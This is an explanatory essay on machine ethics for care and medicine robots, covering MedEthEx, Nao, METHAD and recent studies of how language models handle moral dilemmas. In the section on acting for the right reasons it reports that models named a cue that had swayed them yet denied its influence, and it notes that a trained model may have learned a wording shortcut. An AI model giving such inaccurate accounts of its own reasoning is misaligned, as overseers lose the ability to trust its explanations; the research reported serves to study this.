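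The test of GenEth used 28 multiple-choice questions about four subjects: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists answered all of them. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's, and on every question most of the ethicists agreed with it.

The result is weaker than it looks. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases that the program had trained on. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without her, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. The ethicists disagreed with the program most about refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that this decision is so sensitive that a machine is less likely to handle it alone, and that agreement was clearer in the subjects better suited to robots.

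### From adviser to robot

In MedEthEx, a person types in the scores, but a robot needs scores that change while it works. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explain that Nao adjusts its scores over time, using the harm, benefit and timing figures that the overseer enters for each medicine. For example, if harm grew steadily to a maximum of 2 points after eight hours, the score would rise by a quarter of a point each hour.

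Nao chooses what to do by comparing its possible actions in pairs, ranking them, and carrying out the best one. Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with an imaginary care-home robot called EthEl. It reminds a resident to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable, but he is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. EthEl accepts this, because respect for his autonomy outweighs a small benefit, and goes to fetch a book for someone else.

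Later, when the resident will soon be in considerable pain without the medicine, EthEl reminds him again. He ignores the reminder, so EthEl explains the problem. When he still doesn't answer, it tells a nurse. The resident behaves in much the same way both times, but the robot responds differently because the predicted harm has grown. The engineer's timer described at the beginning couldn't make this distinction because it called a nurse after three refusals, whatever the drug.

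*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a robot that uses what it perceives to fill in a table of scores for its possible actions, then chooses among them with the learned principle. The robot can charge its battery, remind or warn a patient, look for something to do, talk to people, or notify the overseer. It has seven duties, including keeping commitments and staying ready for use. More duties can conflict in more ways, so the ethicists have to supply more cases to avoid gaps like the one between the tablet and the syrup.

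### METHAD

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a single program intended to advise on many kinds of medical dilemma. It recommends for or against a treatment, such as continuing a child's chemotherapy against her parents' wishes or giving a treatment that is unlikely to work.

The user answers 20 questions about the patient's health, the likely benefits and risks, and what the patient wants. METHAD offers four levels of decision-making capacity, whereas doctors usually judge a patient either capable or not. If the patient can't decide, METHAD considers any instructions she wrote earlier and what a representative says, and it should give the representative more weight the better he knows her wishes. Meier and colleagues left out justice because there is no agreement on how to distribute healthcare fairly.

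METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted connections. Each node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of beneficence, and each weight sets how strongly one node raises or lowers another. A node multiplies each incoming value by its connection's weight, adds the results, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, and passes that number on. The network repeats these steps until the values settle, and the last node gives a recommendation from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

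Suppose the autonomy node weights the patient's capacity at 0.8 and her being an adult at 0.4 (both figures are invented). If she has full capacity, the total is 1.2, which a common S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns into 0.77. If her capacity is only 0.25, the total is 0.6 and the result is 0.65. A small drop in capacity therefore makes a small difference, whereas in MedEthEx a single point can reverse the answer.

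A genetic algorithm finds the weights. It starts with random sets, keeps those that produce recommendations closest to the ethicists', combines them into new sets, and makes occasional random changes. Meier and colleagues used 69 cases from published casebooks. When a book didn't give an answer, their own ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend. They also made copies of the cases with one value changed, so that the program could learn which facts mattered.

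To test METHAD, they trained it on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. They did this with three different splits and trained ten models on each. On the training cases, the recommendations were wrong by 0.11 on average and agreed with the ethicists 92 per cent of the time, counting 0.5 or more as approval. The results on unseen cases were worse:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Average error | Agreement |
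|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 0.18 | 92% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 0.22 | 81% |
| Treatment unlikely to help | 9 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 0.30 | 27% |

At first, METHAD gave scores that were too high for treating fully competent patients against their will, between 0.3 and 0.6 above the ethicists'. In most of its training cases, a treatment with large benefits and few risks was the right choice, and the patients usually wanted it. The good result for refusals came after Meier and colleagues added variations in which the patient's autonomy decided the answer. *METHAD*, a web page about the project by Meier, Hein and colleagues, shows how the program scores the case of a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment. The score rises sharply because the benefits are enormous, then falls once the patient's capacity is included,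 and METHAD recommends against intervening.

Many countries give competent adults a legal right to refuse treatment, so a program shouldn't have to learn that right from the proportion of cases in its training data. A hospital could code the right as a fixed rule and use learned weights only where the patient's wishes or capacity are uncertain.

METHAD also covers a different decision from MedEthEx. It recommends whether to give a treatment, but a robot whose patient has just refused a tablet has to choose between asking again, leaving and calling someone.

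### METHAD and ChatGPT

*Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares METHAD with ChatGPT. The comparison is qualitative because METHAD takes numbers and produces a number, while ChatGPT takes and produces text.

Meier relies on a case that Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT in 2023. A woman who is 36 weeks pregnant is in labour and refuses a caesarean section, although a complication could endanger her and the baby. ChatGPT discussed each of the four principles and did well on beneficence and justice. But it repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her decision for the sake of her own health would be ethically the same as overriding it to save the baby. Meier thinks only saving the baby could outweigh her autonomy.

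Both programs therefore had trouble with competent refusals. METHAD's mistake was easier to trace, since people can inspect its weights and compare them with what ethicists would expect. ChatGPT gave only a verbal explanation, which is less reliable. ChatGPT also didn't recommend what to do, whereas METHAD always produces a definite score. The ChatGPT test is three years old, and Meier warns that one model's faults may not appear in its successors. He would still leave real decisions to humans for now and use both kinds of program for teaching.

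The Agent-Deed-Consequence model includes the motives of the people involved, which neither METHAD's number nor ChatGPT's discussion of the four principles covers. The ethicists Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed the model as an account of how people make moral judgements. It combines positive or negative judgements of the person's intentions, the act itself and its results. Allen Coin and Dubljević have suggested it as an alternative basis for programs like METHAD.

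Suppose a son says that his mother would want her medicine. METHAD takes into account how well he knows her wishes, but the Agent-Deed-Consequence model would also take into account whether he has something to gain. That would be very hard for a robot to detect, and its designers would still have to decide how much a good result can make up for a bad motive.

### What people still have to judge

The most serious objection to learning from verdicts is that people make the hardest judgement before the program starts. In MedEthEx, the health worker judges whether a refusal is fully autonomous and enters the answer. In seven of the dilemma's nine combinations of harm and benefit, this input alone determines whether she should accept the refusal or challenge it. If she thought the religious man's beliefs were likely to change, she could score his refusal as not fully autonomous, and the program's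 answer would be to challenge it.

Anderson and colleagues partly address this by including a series of questions for each duty, based on ethicists' knowledge, to help the user choose a score. Two nurses who give the same answers then get the same score, which is an improvement on each going by instinct. They also chose to build an adviser first partly because a health worker can supply information that a machine can't get for itself. That makes sense for an adviser, but a robot alone with a patient would have to call a nurse to the room to ask whether the patient's fear is irrational.

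Another weakness is that the verdicts come from few people. MedEthEx learned from two bioethicists and one member of its own team, and METHAD's team supplied some of the answers itself. Hooker and Kim object that intuitions are inconsistent and vary with morally irrelevant details. They find it odd to build machines to avoid human error and then train them on human intuition.

The Andersons, who would leave disputed cases to humans, reply that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. Their method also keeps a record, so if a patient's daughter wants to know why the robot called a nurse, staff can trace the decision to a line of the rule and the cases behind it. She can then dispute a particular verdict, which she couldn't do if a nurse had acted on a feeling. But agreement from a handful of ethicists shows only that the program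 has copied their views. A mistake they all share, perhaps about correcting false rumours, would count as a success in every test described here.

Hutler and colleagues' doubts about robots that judge or challenge a patient's autonomy apply only partly to Nao, because its principle leaves out the condition that the patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous. The robot weighs the harm, the benefit and the refusal, and contacts the overseer if the harm becomes serious enough. The overseer can then judge the patient's autonomy in person.

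This creates a different problem for patients like the man who refuses antibiotics. MedEthEx would advise his doctor to accept his decision as final, but Nao would keep reminding him and reporting him as the danger grew, because it cannot detect that his refusal is fully autonomous. The doctor should be able to record that she has accepted his refusal, so the robot stops offering him the drug until he asks for it or she reviews the decision.

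## Whether language models have learned ethical frameworks or imitate them

MedEthEx learned a four-line rule from four cases that anyone can read. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, including philosophy books, hospital guidelines and online arguments, and nobody can look up the rule behind a particular answer. When a model recommends accepting a patient's refusal of treatment, it may have learned to respect autonomy, or it may only be repeating what people usually write about such patients.

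A model that has learned an ethical principle should be able to do four things. They run from the weakest evidence of learning to the strongest:

1. State the principle, for example by explaining that a competent adult may refuse medicine.
2. Apply it to new cases, such as a patient who refuses an inhaler instead of a tablet.
3. Hold to it when irrelevant wording changes. The model's advice shouldn't depend on whether "accept" or "ask again" comes first in a list of options.
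4. Act on it for the right reasons. The model should recommend leaving because the patient refused, not because she said "please".

People don't always acquire these abilities in the same order. An experienced nurse may respect patients' refusals throughout her career without being able to define autonomy.

### Stating the principle

Language models define ethical principles easily, but this shows little about how they will apply them. In the caesarean case, for example, ChatGPT discussed autonomy but confused the woman's wishes with medical advice. Similarly, *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* argues that high scores on medical exams don't show that a model can handle a conflict between principles. *Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios*, a pilot survey of the older model GPT-4, found that ethical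 misalignment was the most common fault (7 of 13).

Models can at least use a principle that someone gives them. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models on four collections of moral scenarios. Prompts that set out values and an ethical theory produced more accurate answers than prompts that only asked for a verdict. One of the best combinations paired the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of universal values with care ethics. But a model that does well with the theory in its prompt may not apply it when the prompt leaves it out.

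### Applying it to new cases

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained a small model to follow one framework at a time and then removed the card. They used 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, each offering two actions. In one, the choice is whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who can't fight now but soon will be able to. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and An and Du used its choices as the correct answers. Claude chose to kill the soldier as a utilitarian and refused under the other two frameworks.

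An and Du kept only the 171 dilemmas on which the three frameworks disagreed, because when the frameworks agree, a model's answer can't show which one it is following. They trained on 119 and tested on 50 others, using prompts that didn't mention any framework.

The model was trained with reinforcement learning, in which it writes several answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the framework's action, lost 1 point for choosing the other action and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points.

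| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as a utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained as a deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training the model as a virtue ethicist brought no improvement. An and Du suggest that this is because it already leaned that way.

A score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer 96 per cent of the time. The score for a framework $f$ is

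$$\frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{g} e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

where $s_f$ is how often the model chooses that framework's action, the sum covers all three frameworks, and a small $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose a model chooses the utilitarian action in 80 per cent of dilemmas, and the deontological and virtue actions in 40 per cent each. If $\tau$ is 0.1, its utilitarian score is 0.965. (These figures are invented.)

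An and Du also report each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new dilemmas. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

The utilitarian result is still good evidence that the model learned something that carries over to new dilemmas, since it hadn't seen the test dilemmas. It is less clear what it learned, because the test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas and had the same format. In the dataset, the deontological answer was the first of the two actions about three quarters of the time, and in the soldier's case that action begins with "I refuse". A model could do well by learning to prefer refusals, without learning anything about duty.

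Altered versions of famous cases can expose this kind of shortcut, in which a model recognises a case instead of applying a principle to it. *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang, 2025) altered a standard case in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the new version the parents had agreed to the transfusion, but some models still recommended overriding their refusal.

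### Changing the words

If a model has learned a principle, rewording a case shouldn't change the model's verdict unless the new wording changes the facts. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small models on four scenarios. They wrote three versions of each scenario for each of three frameworks and checked every pair of answers for contradictions.

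In one scenario, a dying woman with dementia wakes up terrified every morning and asks where her husband is. He died five years ago, but her child tells her he is at the shops. In the deontological versions of this case, 7 of the 9 pairs of answers conflicted, which is the 78 per cent that Nokhiz and colleagues give as their highest rate. Adding up the pairs in their tables, 36 for each framework, gives 9 conflicts for deontology, 7 for utilitarianism and 3 for virtue ethics, or about 18 per cent overall.

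Even that may overstate the problem. One version of the dementia case stresses the duty to tell the truth and another stresses the duty to protect a vulnerable person, so a careful deontologist's answers might also differ in emphasis. To find contradictions, Nokhiz and colleagues used AI agents and human annotators to turn the answers into logical statements. But their worked example for this case isn't clearly a contradiction, because the two answers could both be true. In one, whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences, and in the other, it depends on weighing honesty against harm.

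Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner method with larger models in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked a model to choose between two options, such as saving three men or four women. They then repeated the question with a cue favouring one option, and again with the same cue favouring the other. The cues included an emotional appeal, a claim about a survey, and three examples of earlier choices.

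A cue shifted the models' choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points in these rescue dilemmas, 17.7 points in a test of social stereotypes and 12.3 points in a set of everyday dilemmas. Repeating the original question without a cue changed the results by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the shifts. In an extreme case about stereotypes of old people, DeepSeek chose one group 47 per cent of the time. Adding one sentence about whom a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed this to 2 or 95 per cent, depending on which group the sentence named.

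In the rescue dilemmas, letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect of emotional appeals and other social pressure by about 65 per cent. But it more than tripled the effect of the three examples, because the models often treated them as clues to a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. A robot that reads a ward's records might likewise take three overridden refusals as evidence that the staff want it to override the fourth.

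Some changes of this kind are justified. Blandfort and colleagues use "I personally would prefer" as one of their cues. A bedside robot should change its choice if a patient says those words about her own medicine, but give them much less weight if a visitor says them. To pass this test, a model has to distinguish the two cases, and ignoring everyone's preferences would be just as bad as yielding to all of them.

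### Acting for the right reasons

Blandfort and colleagues asked models to explain a sample of their answers, including cases where a cue had backfired and pushed the model's choices the opposite way. In 78 per cent of the backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Most of these cases came from GPT-5.2. Cues backfired much less often with DeepSeek, which usually admitted the effect when they did. A robot's explanation of why it left the bedside could therefore be wrong even if it sounded fluent and sincere.

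Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked inside three models instead. Language models turn the text they process into long lists of numbers. Shi gave the models short scenarios and asked whether an action was acceptable, either under a rule or given its effects on the people involved. A simple classifier, called a probe, then learned to identify from the numbers which kind of question the model had received.

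Shi found one pattern inside the models that tracked whether a question was about rules or consequences, and a separate pattern that tracked whether the right answer was "acceptable". Strengthening the first pattern changed the models' judgements. On ten questions about rules for which the corresponding question about consequences had the opposite answer, it raised the number of correct answers from four to seven. The models therefore do more than sort questions from lenient to strict.

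But the probe did poorly on new wording. On 32 questions that Shi wrote by hand, it identified the kind of question correctly 19 times, while a simple keyword search got 24 right. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five. On neutral questions, the pattern also didn't predict whether a model's own reasoning appealed to rules or consequences. A model can detect that a question is about a rule without being committed to following that rule, and Shi concludes only that the models are sensitive to the style of a moral question.

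Models could also start with one principle and finish with another. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models answer 1,200 moral questions in four steps. Another model then scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical frameworks. The highest-scoring framework changed in 55 to 58 per cent of the moves from one step to the next, and stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18 per cent of the answers.

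This is weaker evidence of a lack of commitment than it seems, because the leading framework often had only about 35 of the 100 points and a small change in emphasis could replace it. The models were also instructed to consider several perspectives in the third step, where all three leaned towards utilitarianism.

Switching between frameworks isn't necessarily a mistake. A nurse who first considers what would help her patient, and then whether the patient has the right to refuse, is applying principlism. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues made six OpenAI models keep to one framework while reasoning step by step, and the models' accuracy fell from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent. This doesn't prove that mixing frameworks is better ethics, because the benchmarks' correct answers mostly reflect everyday judgements, some of which a strict utilitarian would reject.

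Answers with unstable reasoning were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion, which suggests a practical danger. If the same is true at a bedside, a relative who argues well might talk the robot out of accepting a patient's refusal.

### A kidney for one of two patients

The most stable moral view in this research is one that most people reject. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) adapted an earlier study in which people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking, and the other didn't. The options were to choose either patient or to decide at random.

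Twelve language models agreed with people that patients are responsible for such habits, with an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.42 for people. But 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, while models did so only 24.7 per cent of the time when they answered without reasoning first and 9.4 per cent of the time when they reasoned first. Most models nearly always chose at random. The models also rated deciding by the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

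This preference persisted when the wording changed, for example from "decide randomly" to "flip a coin", and in cases about lung cancer and hip replacements. When models rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose at random, their written reasoning usually mentioned the responsibility but gave fairness as the reason to disregard it. That looks like a principle of equal treatment, although Blandfort and colleagues' results are a reason not to take written reasoning at face value.

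The models also rated the patient much less responsible when he had no access to information about the risks, whereas people's ratings barely changed. This resembles the idea behind informed consent, and it is an encouraging sign for using such models in a robot whose patient may have misheard the name of a drug.

The gap between models and people doesn't show that the models are wrong. Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on whether a patient's behaviour should affect who gets treatment. The gap also doesn't appear in every model, since Llama-4-Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the habit.

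### The models that researchers tested

The letter B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 12 open models, from Llama-3.2 (3B) to Mistral Large (123B) |
| An and Du | Qwen3-4B |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B |
| Shi | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B |
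| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for the four-step answers; GPT-5 and five smaller or older OpenAI models for the single-framework experiment |
| Blandfort and colleagues | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

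The evidence about training and internal patterns comes from the smallest models, partly because researchers can only examine the internals of models whose parameters they can access. None of these studies covers the leading models of autumn 2026. Those models may be more consistent, but someone would have to repeat the tests to find out.

### The argument that ethics can't be written as rules

Some philosophers think better models won't help, because ethics isn't something a machine can follow. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made an argument of this kind about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). In outline, it goes as follows:

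1. To act rightly in all the situations it might meet, an agent needs either a complete set of moral rules or moral judgement of its own.
2. Nobody can write a complete set of moral rules, meaning rules that would lead even someone with no moral judgement to the right answer every time.
3. Machines can only follow rules, so they have no moral judgement.
4. Therefore, nobody can rely on a machine to act rightly in all those situations.

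The second premise is plausible. Suppose a programmer specifies that pushing the cup away counts as a refusal. The patient may push it away because the water is too hot, and if the programmer adds an exception for hot water, the robot still has to judge whether the heat is her real objection.

A medicine robot doesn't need a complete set of rules, though. MedEthEx's rule covers all 18 combinations of its inputs, and a robot could call a nurse about anything its rules don't cover, although it would have to recognise those situations. The argument is therefore stronger against a robot that has to handle every situation alone than against one with a narrow job and a nurse to call.

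Language models challenge the third premise more strongly, because nobody writes their moral rules. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the model's answers resemble its examples, much as a child learns to recognise rudeness without a definition. A defender of the argument can reply that the trained model is still a program, which works out its answers by arithmetic. That is true, but the second premise uses "rule" in a different sense, to mean a principle that a person could state and apply. The premise doesn't rule out that a complicated enough calculation could match a good nurse's judgement, and a nurse's brain may obey physical laws just as strictly as the program follows its arithmetic.

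So the argument doesn't rule out a machine that learns to judge well. Whether any machine has done so is a question for experiments.

### Copying the majority

Critics of learning from examples reply that such a machine only copies the most common opinion in its training data. Some systems come close to this by design. Delphi, which Nokhiz and colleagues describe, learned from 1.7 million moral judgements by crowd workers. Chakraborty and colleagues trained small models to reproduce a larger model's reasoning and decisions. An and Du's model learned Claude's idea of what a utilitarian would do, including any mistakes in it.

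Copying the majority would be worst for patients with unusual reasons for refusing treatment. If most of the refusals in a model's training data come from frightened or confused people, the model might treat a patient who refuses a capsule because it contains pork gelatine as frightened too, and try to reassure her when she only needs a different capsule. Nokhiz and colleagues cite research suggesting that systems trained on averaged preferences lose variety in people's values.

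The kidney study shows that the criticism is too simple. Two thirds of people chose the patient without the harmful habit, but most models didn't. The models may have copied a different group, such as medical ethicists or the people companies pay to rate models' answers. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that training to avoid apparent discrimination fully explains the gap, because the models called the majority's choice unfair and reasoning widened the gap. This evidence is inconclusive, since the same training could also teach a model to call that choice unfair.

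Student nurses also start by copying, but a good one may later notice that the ward treats confused patients badly, and object. MedEthEx's case of the false rumours could provide a similar test for a machine. If a model trained on the ethicists' verdicts recommended correcting the rumours instead of simply accepting the patient's refusal, and did the same in other cases of misinformation, it would have gone beyond what it was taught in a way that copying can't easily explain.

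### Character formed by practice

Virtue ethics offers a different account of how learning from examples could lead to good judgement. It holds that the right action is what a person of good character would do. Aristotle thought that people become generous by practising generosity until it comes easily, and that they need practical wisdom to see what generosity requires in a particular case. Virtue ethics appeals to some machine ethicists because it describes a way of learning and doesn't depend on a complete set of rules. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested in *Moral Machines* (2009) that virtues could help combine coded principles with learned ones.

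A care home might choose patience, honesty and kindness as its robot's virtues, and ask experienced nurses to correct the robot on the ward. Over several months it could learn to wait until a patient has finished her phone call before offering the tablet, or to speak more quietly when her neighbour is asleep, without anyone having to write a rule for each case.

However, virtues can conflict. Nokhiz and colleagues describe an employee who has repeatedly broken company rules but shows real remorse. One version of the question describes keeping him as merciful, and another describes dismissing him as steadfast. Similarly, offering a patient her medicine for the fourth time could look like devotion or stubbornness. Aristotle would leave such cases to practical wisdom, but that is the ability the designers were hoping to build.

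An and Du's failure to strengthen virtue ethics through training doesn't show much about this proposal. They defined each framework by the actions it favours, and a single choice between two actions reveals little about character. Virtue also depends on how someone acts. For example, two robots could both leave when a patient refuses, but one could make a remark that makes the patient feel guilty.

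Aristotle would probably not call a well-trained robot virtuous. He distinguished doing a just act from acting as a just person does, which requires knowing what one is doing, choosing the act for its own sake and acting from a settled character. Reinforcement learning rewards the act, and in An and Du's experiment it also rewarded the vocabulary. It might still produce a dependable habit of honesty, and a patient who wants to know what is in her tablet would benefit from that habit whether or not it counts as virtue.

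### Judging reliably and being responsible

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even a machine that always chose correctly could not act for the right reasons, whether or not ethics can be written as rules. They compare it to a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of racial hatred. In a care home, the equivalent might be a nurse who accepts every refusal because she wants to go home early.

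This nurse's fault is partly practical, because she would start pressing patients to take their tablets if a new form made refusals take an hour to record. Researchers can test a robot for the same fault without settling whether it has a mind. They could have one patient agree to the medicine rudely and another refuse it charmingly, then vary the time of day, the paperwork and the presence of relatives. If the robot gives the medicine to the rude patient and not to the charming one, whatever else changes, it is responding to what each patient decided. The same result over enough trials would be good evidence that it judges refusals reliably.

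The other part is the nurse's motive, which reflects badly on her even if no patient suffers for it. Trials of behaviour can't show that a robot has a motive, or that it understands what deciding about her own body means to a patient. Perfect scores also wouldn't make the robot responsible, if responsibility requires the free choice and understanding in Himma's definition of a moral agent.

Someone can also be responsible without being reliable. A competent nurse at the end of a double shift understands refusals and can answer for what she does, but she may handle them less consistently than a machine. A care home that wants a robot to handle refusals on its own needs evidence that the robot is reliable, but it would need a very different kind of evidence to blame the robot for a mistake.

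## Why the same ethical code can produce different behaviour in different robots

Suppose a care home tests one medicine robot until it is satisfied with how the robot handles refusals, then buys ten more with the same software. The new robots may not behave like the first.

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and the same internal state, meaning everything the program has stored so far. For a robot, this comes down to two equations:

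$$a_t = f(o_t, s_t) \qquad\qquad s_{t+1} = g(o_t, s_t)$$

A robot's commands depend on its sensor readings and stored state as well as its code. Two robots running the same code are certain to issue the same commands only if they start in the same state and their sensors keep reporting the same values. Engineers can arrange these conditions in a simulator, but they almost never hold at two different bedsides, or at the same bedside on different evenings.

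The same command can have different effects in different robots, because a longer arm or a worn wheel changes the resulting movement. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* (Küçükuncular, 2026) distinguishes how well a system reasons about ethics from how it behaves in a particular setting. Eleven robots with the same program could reason equally well and still behave differently.

Most small differences between robots have no effect on what they do. If one robot's microphone records a patient's "no" slightly louder than another's, both robots will probably do the same thing. Small differences matter when an input is close to a threshold in the program, and ethical programs tend to have many thresholds.

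### Two robots and one refusal

Small differences in how two robots assess a situation can make them act differently under the same rule. The program MedEthEx learned a four-line rule from ethicists' verdicts. Suppose engineers put this rule into two robots, and each robot works out the scores from its own sensors instead of relying on a health worker. A patient refuses a tablet, and without it she will probably suffer some harm and lose some benefit. Each row below gives the scores for accepting her refusal minus the scores for trying again.

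| | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | −2 | −2 | +3 | Accept |
| Robot B | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |

Robot A classifies the refusal as fully autonomous. This gives a 3 on autonomy, which satisfies the first line of the rule, so the robot accepts the refusal. Robot B registers signs of confusion, perhaps because its microphone missed half of her answer, and scores her autonomy one step lower. Accepting now satisfies none of the four lines. Trying again has the differences (2, 2, −2), which satisfy the third line, so robot B asks her again.

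Both robots applied the rule correctly, but at most one classified the patient correctly. An inspector who compared their code would find no difference, so she would need a record of the scores to see why the robots behaved differently.

If the medicine mattered little to her health, both robots would accept her refusal even though they score it differently, so they agree when a mistake would do the least damage.

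If two robots each misclassified one refusal in ten (an invented rate) and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree about 18 per cent of refusals (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Robots with the same model of microphone would probably make many of the same mistakes, so they would disagree less often without being any more accurate.

### Where the differences come from

Differences in sensors are the most obvious cause. If a patient refuses by shaking her head, a robot with only a microphone detects silence and may ask again. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes giving the software a document, called an Embodiment Profile, that describes what the robot's body can do, what kinds of evidence its sensors provide, and where its parts are relative to its base. Engineers can then move the software to another robot by swapping the profile. If the profile lists no camera, the software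 could ask the patient to answer aloud, but it would still miss a refusal from a patient who can't speak.

Robots also differ in what they can do. A robot that can't climb stairs has no duty to prevent a fall upstairs, but Hutler and colleagues add that it may be responsible for phoning the emergency services if it can perceive that someone up there is hurt. A rule such as "prevent harm where you can" would require a robot that can climb stairs to go up, but would require the other robot only to call for help, and nothing at all if it couldn't hear the fall either. The same goes for strength. A safety test in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind, gives a model the limits of its robot, which can lift 10 kilograms with each arm and must never lift more than 20. If that robot finds a patient on the floor, it should fetch a nurse, whereas a robot built for lifting people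 might help the patient up.

Designers should want differences like these, because it would be much worse if both robots tried to lift her. The difference between robots A and B is harder to defend, because the patient and her reasons were the same for both.

Differences in timing and calibration can make two robots of the same model behave differently. Nao's scores change as a dose becomes overdue. If one robot starts counting when the dose was due and another starts when it reaches the bedside 40 minutes later, the second will call the nurse 40 minutes later. Small differences in starting time also affected Winfield's rescue trials. Timing matters within a single movement too. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, a recent Google DeepMind model identifies the moment to stop or finish an action with 91.3 per cent accuracy and is off by 0.96 seconds on average. A delay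 of that length could cause a robot lifting a cup to a patient's lips to spill water on her if she turns her head away.

Memory is part of the internal state, so two robots with different histories are in different states. A robot that has worked on a ward since Monday may have recorded that a patient refuses tablets before breakfast but takes them afterwards. A replacement with the same code but no such record wakes her at seven to offer them. Robots that keep learning can come to behave even more differently, for example if the nurses on one ward praise persistence and the nurses on another discourage it. The Andersons avoided this in Nao by fixing its principle before use.

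People respond to a robot's body as well as its words. Küçükuncular points out that robots can influence people through position, closeness and touch, which can make the robots harder to refuse. A tall humanoid leaning over a patient's bed could put more pressure on the patient than a waist-high robot at the door, even if both say "Would you like your tablet now?" The humanoid's log might then show fewer refusals, and a manager could mistake that for better care.

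Language models can add randomness. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model recommends leaving in 95 per cent of its answers to one particular description of a refusal. Over 20 identical refusals, the chance that it recommends something else at least once is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. (The 95 per cent is invented.)

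Engineers can reduce this variation by always taking the most likely word, or by storing the number that starts the random sequence, which makes that number part of the internal state. Even then, small rounding differences between computers can occasionally change a word. A model without any randomness can also give different advice when someone rewords the case, as the tests of language models showed, and two robots rarely describe a patient in exactly the same words.

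### One model in several bodies

Training data for robots is expensive to collect, so engineers want one model that can control many bodies. Google DeepMind launched Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 with the slogan "One brain. For any robot" (ETV Bharat, *Gemini Robotics 2*, 2026). Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support part of that claim.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The same trained model controlled the two-armed robot ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the humanoid Apollo, without further training for any of them. ALOHA could do tasks that the training data showed only on the Franka arms, and vice versa. Apollo also picked up skills from ALOHA's data. Models trained on only one kind of robot did poorly on such tasks.

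The transfer had limits. A training method meant to bring out what the bodies had in common helped the humanoid less than the other robots, and the researchers suggest its body may be too different. They also compared models by alternating them on the same robot in the same workspace, because results can vary between robots and surroundings. A care home that buys eleven robots can't remove that variation by using a single robot in a single workspace.

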